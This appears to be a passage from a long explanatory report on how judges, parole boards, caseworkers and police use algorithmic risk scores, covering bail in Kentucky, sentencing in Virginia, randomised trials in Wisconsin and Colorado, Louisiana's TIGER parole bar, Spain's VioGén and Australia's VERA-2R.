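The most useful precaution is to publish the four counts of the error table for each group, at the cut-off the court uses. Anyone can then calculate every measure in the COMPAS dispute that treats the score as a yes-or-no prediction. ProPublica published these counts, so other researchers could check its conclusions, and the error in its claim about likelihood ratios is easy to find. The agency should also publish the reoffending rate for each score, since merging scores into categories can hide differences within a category.

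Error counts should cover combined groups such as Black women, because errors that balance out across all women may not balance out within smaller groups. But error rates are less certain for smaller groups, so an agency should not report a small difference between groups as evidence of bias, or the lack of a clear difference as evidence of fairness.

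## What judges, officials and lawyers do with a score

A risk score affects a defendant only if it changes someone's decision, so studies of its accuracy can't show whether it reduces crime or detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat accuracy and effect as separate questions and point out that even a very accurate recommendation may change little if judges routinely disregard it.

Suppose a judge disagrees with a tool's prediction for 30 of 100 defendants, and the prediction is right for 20 of the 30. If she always followed the tool, she would correct 20 mistakes and make 10 new ones, a net gain of 10. If she followed it in only three of the 30 cases, picked at random, the expected net gain would be one case in 100, which few studies could detect.

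### From a score to a recommendation

A score is a prediction, and someone has to decide what the court should do about it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes four arrangements that differ in how much discretion they leave the decision-maker.

| What the decision-maker receives | Example |
|---|---|
| No score | A bail hearing without a tool |
| A score | Bail in Kentucky in the spring of 2011 |
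| A score and a recommendation | Bail in Kentucky from June 2011; felony sentencing in Virginia |
| A rule that settles the matter | Eligibility for parole in Louisiana since 2024 |

Kentucky's tool at the time was a checklist worth up to 24 points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer told a judge the risk level over the phone, but not the points, and the judge set bail within minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

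About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release without money bail only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, but it could have used the same checklist to recommend money bail for nearly everybody.

American states have mostly left such recommendations advisory. According to *Judging Risk*, criminal justice also has essentially no regulations, such as standards for judicial review, on how officials should use risk assessment.

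### Kentucky's bail law

In 2018 the law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law took effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Judges then gradually returned to their earlier practices, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

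The early increase also overstates how many people the law kept out of jail, because some of them would have paid bail and gone home anyway. *Roadblock to Reform*, a 2018 American Constitution Society brief by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, reports that total releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose by four percentage points. They would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, so the law achieved about a ninth of its potential effect.

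Albright asked whether the recommendation itself influenced judges, who already knew the risk level. Her data cover about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. She compared how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. If release without money bail had risen by 15 percentage points in the first group and by two in the second, for example, she would have attributed 13 points to the recommendation.

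She also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point limit, before and after June 2011. The earlier period matters because judges may treat "moderate" and "high" defendants differently even without a recommendation. By both methods, the recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to release a defendant without money bail. The increase was 10 to 15 percentage points across all low- and moderate-risk cases.

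Since the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, Albright suggests that the recommendation gave them cover. In her model, a judge who requires money risks jailing a person who cannot pay. A judge who does not require it risks public blame if the person then commits a crime. The judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of blame.

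Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of being detained if the judge sets money bail and a 20% chance of misconduct if released without it, and the judge regards blame for misconduct as three times as bad as an unnecessary detention. The expected loss is 0.5 with money bail and 0.6 with release, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation, blame may be only twice as bad. The expected loss from release then falls to 0.4, and the judge releases the defendant even though the estimated risk is still 20%.

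The results fit this account, but they also fit others. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature, and others may have preferred not to give a reason for departing from it. The data also cover less than three months before the law. They stop well before 2016, so they can't explain why the effect faded. Kentucky stopped using this version of the tool in 2013, which may account for some of the later decline.

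Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 eligible defendants. In the first, 200 are Black and judges raise the rate of release without money bail by 20 percentage points. In the second, 600 are Black and judges raise it by five. Across both counties, the rate then rises by 15 points for white defendants and about nine for Black defendants, even if every judge treats both groups alike. Auditors would find this gap in statewide data but might miss it if they examined each judge separately.

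Kentucky also tried taking the decision away from judges. Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme reduced the hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. For every 100 people arrested, there were about 86 fewer days in jail, or 26 fewer for each additional missed court date. Because release was automatic, this effect did not depend on persuading judges. The programme covered only minor cases, so the results don't show what automatic release would do for people with serious charges.

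### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's tool recommends diverting some low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to it by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. These changes roughly offset each other, and neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved.

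Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges departed from the tool's recommendations in consistent ways. Age, marital status and employment all predicted leniency, and young, unmarried or jobless defendants were among those whose treatment differed from the tool's advice. Prediction and punishment conflict most clearly over age. Youth raises a risk score, but many judges regard it as a reason for mercy, so a judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may still agree with the tool about the risk.

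In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The largest change would have been an increase in imprisonment for defendants under 23 relative to older defendants. Racial disparities might have grown slightly. In practice, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants in the courts that seemed to use it most.

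Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that full compliance would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation may underestimate that increase because it assigns imprisoned people the reoffending rate of released people with the same score, which ignores the selective labels problem.

### The trial in Dane County

Courts often adopt a tool together with other reforms, so researchers who compare outcomes over time can attribute the other reforms' effects to the tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers avoided this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which judges would see the Public Safety Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first randomised field trial of risk scores in judicial decisions. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) published analyses of the trial.

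In the sample of 1,891 cases, judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases where judges did not see it. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

The 70% measures agreement, not influence. A judge who has never seen the assessment will still release most people with short records and minor charges, as it recommends. Only the difference between the two groups of cases can show whether the assessment changed any decisions.

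The trial is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. The main outcomes occurred in nearly 30% of cases. If the cases were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their rates would be about plus or minus four percentage points. The trial could easily have missed an improvement of two points, which would affect 200 people a year in a court with 10,000 annual cases. False positive and false negative rates are even less certain, because each is calculated from only some of the defendants.

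Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed this trial and found, as described earlier, that the assessment's recommendations on cash bail led to more errors than judges' own decisions. If they are right, persuading judges to follow the assessment more often would not have helped.

### Do overrides improve on the tool?

A high override rate may mean that judges have relevant information that the tool lacks, or that they are adding mistakes of their own. Comparing lenient and strict judges, as in the New York studies described earlier, can help determine which.

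Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, but the judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 12 fail, meaning they miss court or are rearrested. The court randomly assigns similar defendants to other judges, who release nearly everybody, and their results imply that 20 of the 100 would have failed if all had been released. Eight of the 20 she detained would therefore have failed, a rate of 40%. Detaining 20 defendants at random would have given a rate of 20%, so her overrides added useful information. If 16 of the released defendants had failed instead of 12, the rate among the detained would have been 20%, and her overrides would have been no better than chance.

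Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used random assignment in this way to study 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and others did worse. To learn why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. These facts helped predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the weaker ones.

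The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. With so few judges, these patterns are only suggestive, but a court can use them to give its judges specific advice, which is more useful than telling them to override less often.

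This result does not necessarily conflict with Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that judges did better than the Public Safety Assessment, or with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding in New York that an algorithm could do better than judges, because the three studies compared different tools and different judges. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on local data. An average over a whole court can also hide the two kinds of judge that Angelova and colleagues found.

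### How much the field evidence supports

In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest" effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. They give most weight to the Dane County trial because of its design. Older studies were more favourable. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, Viljoen and colleagues found that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. Those reductions would correspond to a fall in incarceration from 50% to 39%, and in reoffending from 30% to 27%.

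An 11-point fall in incarceration would be substantial, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and agencies that adopt a tool may already be trying to imprison fewer people. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, although it tested only one tool in one county. The Kentucky results are compatible with both, because they show that a recommendation can quickly change the type of bail judges set but have much less effect on who stays in jail.

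The evidence on race is similarly mixed. Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles found little sign that tools affect racial groups differently, but it also found few good studies. Results from Kentucky, and from the Virginia courts that used the tools most, suggest that a small average effect can leave out one group.

### Deferring, ignoring and quoting selectively

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign among judges of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too much, which lawyers often worry about. Judges often override scores, and in Virginia the risk tool's influence weakened over time. Laboratory studies also suggest that people resist advice. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's.

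However, Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where officials had miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. Sentences moved towards the wrong recommendation, so at least some judges gave weight to the incorrect number. Officials may defer to scores more often than judges do, particularly where training discourages them from setting the score aside, as in the Dutch probation service.

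Officials can also defer to a score to avoid blame. Albright describes how a prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. An official who remembers such a case may follow a high score that she thinks is wrong. Her superiors will never find out whether it was wrong, because a detained person cannot commit the crime the score was meant to predict.

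In Pennsylvania, the larger problem is that judges ignore the score. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a researcher interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials about a new sentencing tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The study attributes this to how the courts and the state's sentencing commission handled the tool rather than to fear of automation. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges read before sentencing, and the commission had changed the tool after years of opposition.

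Activists, lawyers and academics had brought about those changes at public hearings, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The commission's compromise therefore seems to have made the tool less objectionable to its critics and less helpful to judges. But interviews can't establish how judges would have sentenced without it, and a judge may be unaware of a score's influence or reluctant to admit it.

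Lawyers can also use scores selectively in court. As noted earlier, Catalan prosecutors have cited RisCanvi scores that prison staff had already overridden. Each side has a reason to mention the scores that help its case, so a judge who relies on the parties will get a biased selection. Old scores make selective use easier. Catalan prisons are supposed to assess every prisoner every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records, so the latest score may date from before a prisoner finished treatment.

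Prison staff could prevent much of this by keeping the original score, the corrected score and the reason for the change on the same page, with dates. Deleting the original would hide how often staff disagree with the tool, and leaving it unmarked would allow a lawyer to quote it as if it were current.

### Louisiana's TIGER

Louisiana's legislature made a risk score decisive. The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a tool that the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed with a federal grant of $1.75 million. They wanted to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training.

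Louisiana began to use TIGER scores in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. At that stage the scores could help a prisoner. LSU describes how Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years, partly because his TIGER scores were low for both risk and needs.

In 2024 Louisiana's legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone convicted of crimes committed after 1 August. Most people already in prison could still apply, but only if the risk-scoring tool TIGER rated them low risk. ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven experts told the reporters that no other state used risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole.

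One of the prisoners was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, officials cancelled it because of his moderate score. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record when he appeared before the parole board in 2021. A warden praised his work in prison, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

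One success illustrates what a hearing can add, though it does not prove that prisoners with moderate scores are safe to release. Most of TIGER's items concern the past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and none covers what a prisoner has done to reform. Alexander could not have lowered his score by behaving better, and it did not fall when he became too frail for much of what he did when he was younger.

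The new purpose also requires a new cut-off. A false positive that once wasted a place on a training course can now lead to years in prison, so a cut-off that suited the first use will usually be too low for the second.

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that it would let the board concentrate on the most deserving prisoners. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Several legal scholars think the law may breach the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime.

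Parole has since become rare. A later ProPublica analysis compared the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with his first two years in office.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases. The fall in hearings therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop in releases, and the lower grant rate for the rest. TIGER can have directly affected only the number of hearings, and nobody has measured by how much. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores, not counting the cases of people who never got a hearing date. The new law also requires three years of clean conduct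 instead of one. The board's director, Francis Abbott, adds that an earlier reform had already released many of the prisoners with the simplest cases.

The chairman's message in the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the board's decisions as "careful, individualized reviews". That can be true only of prisoners who get a hearing. In May 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reported a forecast that the state's prison population would double by 2034. The forecast covers the whole rollback of parole, so it does not isolate the effect of the scores.

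### A predictor that public defenders left unused

Lawyers who are free to ignore a prediction may never look at it. Abrams, Collopy, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts a client's sentence. They report in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* that the lawyers used it too rarely for anyone to measure its effect on sentences.

The software was meant to help with plea bargaining. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) published an appeal for a partner office, apparently for the same project. The software would estimate the range of likely outcomes from facts such as the offence and criminal record. If a prosecutor offered four years and similar clients usually received two or three, the lawyer would have a reason to hold out for less. The lawyer might also use the estimate to reassure a sceptical client that an offer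 was good. The researchers intended to choose at random which lawyers received the software first.

Random assignment helps little if hardly any lawyers use the software. Suppose that lawyers with access open it in 5% of their cases, and that it shortens sentences by 10% in those cases. The average sentence in their group then falls by only 0.5%, far less than the ordinary variation between cases. Comparing only the lawyers who chose to use the software would bring back the selection bias that randomisation was meant to remove, because those lawyers may be more diligent or have harder cases.

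The lawyers made little use of the software, even though they had been enthusiastic beforehand and it predicted sentences better than they did. Abrams and colleagues used interviews and a prediction quiz to identify three obstacles. The lawyers were used to their own way of working and doubted that new software would be worth the effort of changing it. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. Others were put off by ethical questions about its design.

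The second objection is stronger than the accuracy result might suggest. Software that is more accurate on average can still be wrong in a particular case. For example, a lawyer may know that the victim has asked the judge for mercy, which would make the software's estimate too high for that client. But the sensible response is to start from the estimate and adjust it, which a lawyer can't do without using the software.

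Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 14 people who work in public defence across the United States and found that cost was one of the obstacles to their use of AI. Time is another obstacle, because the overworked lawyers who could benefit most from a quick estimate also have the least time to learn a new program. Putting the estimate in the case file they already open would remove one reason for ignoring it, but it would not resolve their doubts about what it leaves out.

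## Risk scores in civil proceedings: child protection, protective orders and preventive detention

Risk scores can contribute to people losing their children or their liberty even when nobody has charged them with a new crime. Child-protection agencies use scores to choose which families to investigate. Police use them to decide how closely to protect a woman from a violent partner, and governments cite them to keep people detained after their sentences end. The law generally treats these measures as protection rather than punishment, so it often requires less proof than for a criminal conviction.

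| Decision | Standard of proof | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, usually for a fixed term |
| Ending parental rights (United States) | At least clear and convincing evidence | Their child |
| Civil commitment (United States) | At least clear and convincing evidence | Liberty, with no fixed end |
| Continuing detention for terrorism (Australia) | A "high degree of probability" | Liberty, for up to three years per order |
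| Extended supervision for terrorism (Australia) | Balance of probabilities | Freedom to live without conditions |

People in these proceedings also often have fewer rights. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not guarantee a lawyer to every poor parent who may lose a child, although many states provide one. In 1997 the Court held that the civil commitment of sex offenders is not punishment, so the bans on punishing someone twice or retroactively do not apply.

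The standards of proof are also easy to misread. An Australian government must prove that a man's risk is unacceptable to detain him, not that he will probably offend. A judge might be certain that a man's risk is 10%, consider 10% unacceptable for terrorism, and detain him, even though nine in ten such men would not commit the offence.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its screening tool in 2016. When someone calls the county to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool searches linked public records about the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

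The score predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years if it investigates. Removal is easier to record than abuse, much of which nobody discovers. But removal is the agency's own decision, so the tool partly predicts how the agency will behave. If staff have been quicker to remove children from poor families than from rich ones in similar danger, the tool will give poor families higher scores.

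The score can also cause some of the removals it predicts. Suppose the agency would normally remove 30 of every 100 children with a certain score. If seeing the score leads staff to remove ten more, the next validation study will count those ten as correct predictions, whether or not the children were in danger.

The county's records add another bias because they may show drug treatment a mother gets from a public clinic but do not show treatment she pays for at a private one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) raises the concern that such a tool could penalise families for seeking government help.

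*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. According to the think tank FREOPP, the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in 2026 on the opportunities such analytics offer.

### Does the Allegheny tool widen racial gaps?

Researchers have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about race in Allegheny. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those that the tool would have made alone. They put the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated at 20 percentage points for the tool and nine for the workers. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities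 in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) and confirmed that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial disparity than the workers did.

Other researchers compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the share of Black children investigated fell slightly and the share of white children rose slightly. A later evaluation by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers also found that racial disparities shrank, including in removals from home.

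Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. For example, if the gap was 12 points before the tool was introduced, workers using it could have reduced the gap to nine, even though the tool alone would have widened it to 20. The first result is a reason to avoid automatic decisions, but it doesn't show that giving workers the score made them treat Black families worse.

A software fault provided some evidence about how workers use their discretion. For a time, the county's system miscalculated some of the tool's inputs and showed screeners the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family, including the allegation itself, and some of it evidently contradicted the score.

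Evidence from elsewhere does not suggest a general increase in racial disparity either. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states. Where agencies adopted risk-scoring tools, confirmed findings of maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1%, mainly among Black, Hispanic and lower-risk children. But a confirmation is also an agency's decision, so the fall could mean that fewer children were mistreated or that investigators became less likely to confirm maltreatment.

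### The randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records avoid part of this problem because child-protection staff do not write them. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them to test a tool similar to Allegheny's in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly chose the households for which caseworkers could see a score, and each household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

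The tool used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It did not use the new allegation. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the Allegheny tool in a 2019 county report. Teams of about five people heard the allegation, looked at the score and then discussed whether to investigate. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

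Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a drop of 34 per 1,000 children from a base of 166. This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 children to three more, and it falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment did reach that threshold (p = 0.046), and all six kinds were less common with scores. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. The largest effect was among the worst-off children. With scores, about six children per 1,000 fell into the most harmed 1% of the whole sample, compared with 15 without scores. Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison either, so another trial should test it.

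Teams in both groups investigated about 30% of reports, and their decisions had almost no relationship with the score, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families or from investigating those with high scores more often. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. The score seems to have saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed at home. Their simulations suggest that workers with a score did better than the score alone would have done.

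The evidence on racial disparities is much weaker. Without scores, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk 60 percentage points more often than other children at similar risk, and this gap nearly vanished when teams had scores. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. A simple percentage for a group that small has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

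In the trial, the scores also appeared to halve the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these reductions could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills had reported them as highly significant in earlier versions of the paper because of a software error, which they later found and disclosed.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, observed these discussions more directly, using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, at which caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. A random subset of the reports went to teams that could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report.

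Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found little use in those in between. One described a score of 12 as "a very neutral number for me". They accepted a score when it agreed with their own view. When it disagreed, they usually argued that the tool must be wrong, for instance because it gave too much weight to old reports or lacked information about a recent divorce.

Some of these explanations were well founded, because the tool did not use the current allegation. Others were guesses. Several caseworkers did not know which records the tool used, and one admitted not having read the training material.

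The researchers identified only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team reconsidered a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information because of its score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing an allegation of sexual abuse. Both changes led to more intervention. Across all 207 reports, the scores were not significantly associated with the decisions.

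The scale probably contributed to the confusion. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance, so a score of 10 does not mean half the risk of a score of 20. The screen displayed the percentages too, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

These findings only partly conflict with Grimon and Mills', since neither study found that workers simply followed the score. When teams saw the score may also matter. In Douglas County, they were supposed to look at it after reaching an initial view, when it could only confirm that view or cast doubt on it. In the other county, they saw it before they deliberated, so it could influence which questions they asked. The Douglas County recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and caseworkers who know that researchers are watching may behave differently.

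Scores had a more direct effect in a third trial. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

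The fall in reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than injuries in hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so people will have fewer occasions to report the parents, even if the removal was unnecessary. Together, the three trials suggest that a score's effect depends heavily on who sees it and when.

### VioGén and the danger of a low rating

Most criticism of risk scores concerns people wrongly rated as dangerous. When police assess partner violence, giving a low rating to a woman who needs protection is an equally serious error.

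Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007. When a woman reports violence by a current or former male partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire of 35 items about the attack, the man and her own circumstances. The system then rates the risk of further violence, until recently as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating determines how much protection the police provide and how soon they reassess the case, and it also goes to the judge who decides whether to issue a protective order.

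In 2024 the New York Times described how Lobna Hemid's husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later. Under the police protocol, a low rating normally meant a reassessment after 60 days, so her next reassessment was probably not yet due.

By then, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The newspaper examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Officers could raise a rating they thought was too low, but they accepted the system's result about 95% of the time.

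The 55 cases show that a low rating did not mean a woman was safe, but they do not show that VioGén ranked women no better than chance. Suppose that 80,000 of 100,000 women have a negligible or low rating, and that men kill 56 of these women and 44 of the other 20,000. More than half of the victims then come from the lower categories, but the rate of killing is three times as high in the upper categories (0.22% against 0.07%). Police protection also complicates the comparison, because if it saves some of the women with high ratings, their ratings will look too high.

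Killings occur in about three in 10,000 reported cases, making them far rarer than the pretrial violence that tools already struggle to predict. VioGén's main rating was designed to predict repeated violence in general, and in 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of killing.

A risk rating that is too low can leave a woman worse off than no rating. She may rely on it in deciding that it is safe to return home, and an officer may rely on it in turning to other cases. The man's lawyer can also cite it in opposing a protective order. The rating depends partly on what the woman tells a police officer, perhaps within hours of an attack. If she is afraid of what her partner will do next and therefore denies that he has threatened to kill her, her answer lowers the score.

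In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which abolished the "negligible" category. Every woman with an open case now has at least a low rating and the follow-up that comes with it. This removes a label that could sound like a refusal to believe her. But renaming the bottom category doesn't make the tool better at identifying the women in most danger, and extra follow-up for everybody leaves officers less time for other work unless the police get more staff.

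An unnecessary phone call or patrol is a small burden compared with a missed attack, which is a reason to set a low threshold for basic protection. Measures that restrict the man, such as an order to leave his home, need stronger evidence because a mistake would harm him.

### Experts who score for the side that hired them

About 20 American states and the federal government can confine people they consider sexually dangerous after their prison sentences end. This confinement, called civil commitment, can last for life. The state and the person facing commitment usually each hire a psychologist, and both psychologists may score the person with the same risk assessment tools.

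In Texas commitment cases, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues found that the state's experts tended to give higher scores than the defence's experts gave to the same men, although in theory the two scores should match. Lawyers may have hired experts already known to score high or low, or being hired by one side may have influenced how the experts scored. Separating these two explanations required an experiment.

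Murrie and colleagues published an experiment in 2013, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in two tools, then paid 108 of them to score the same set of offenders' files. Each expert met a lawyer for about 15 minutes before scoring. The researchers led some experts, chosen at random, to believe they were working for the prosecution, and others for the defence.

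Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, on the PCL-R psychopathy checklist. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the same man a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

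Differences were smaller on Static-99R, whose items leave less to judgement. On the PCL-R, the assessor rates traits such as lack of remorse from 0 to 2. An expert who gives five doubtful items the higher of two plausible scores can honestly raise a total from 27 to 32, which crosses the commonly used cut-off of 30 for psychopathy.

The bias did not affect every expert, and the experiment did not include cross-examination, as a trial would. But the effect could be stronger in real cases, because experts work with the same lawyers for much longer and may hope for more work from them. A judge cannot correct the bias by averaging the two scores, since one expert may have shifted by five points and the other not at all.

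Validation studies that use scores from trained researchers or routine staff cannot show how accurate a tool is when one side pays the assessor. It would be more useful to have a third expert score the file without knowing who requested the score. The extra cost is small in commitment cases, where the score may help justify indefinite confinement.

### Australia and the withheld report on VERA-2R

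Australian courts can order people convicted of terrorism offences to be held in prison after their sentences end, or supervised in the community. The government's experts have used VERA-2R, a structured questionnaire on the risk of violent extremism, to support its applications for these orders. In 2018 the Department of Home Affairs commissioned Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University to test VERA-2R and another tool, Radar. The department received their report in May 2020 and withheld it.

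Corner and Taylor, in *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, found that much of the evidence in VERA-2R's manual consisted of theory, second-hand citations and media articles. In an experiment, assessors applied VERA-2R and Radar to written case descriptions. Agreement between assessors fell below an acceptable standard on both tools. VERA-2R predicted poorly. Radar predicted better, but the assessors using it seem to have relied largely on their own knowledge.

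The experiment was too small to settle how well VERA-2R works. The researchers approached 67 people, but only 30 completed their assessments, because of extreme weather and other problems. Some of those 30 recognised the cases. Many of the results were not statistically significant, and Corner and Taylor called for a second round with more assessors.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the tools were no better than flipping a coin, which goes further than the report. Corner and Taylor argued that, given such weak foundations, nobody could reasonably expect the tools to beat chance. They inferred this from the evidence behind the items, and the experiment did not measure it.

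They also objected that VERA-2R covered only 14.2% of the more than 1,500 variables they had identified as associated with radicalisation or terrorism. This criticism is less persuasive, because a tool does not need hundreds of items to predict well, as the two-item formula that nearly matched COMPAS shows. The stronger objection is that the developers had not shown that the included items predicted anything.

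The department continued to defend the tools. The report itself notes that a poor predictor may still help staff plan how to manage someone. But that would not justify using it as evidence for keeping them in prison. *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes a general consensus that VERA-2R needs more research.

### What the secrecy cost

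Abdul Nacer Benbrika was one of the people affected. His 15-year sentence for leading a terrorist organisation was due to end in November 2020. That December, a court in Victoria ordered three more years of detention. Naylor (2024), in *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*, explains that the validity of the risk assessment was a key issue in the case. The department had held the report for seven months and had a legal duty to disclose information that weighed against an order.

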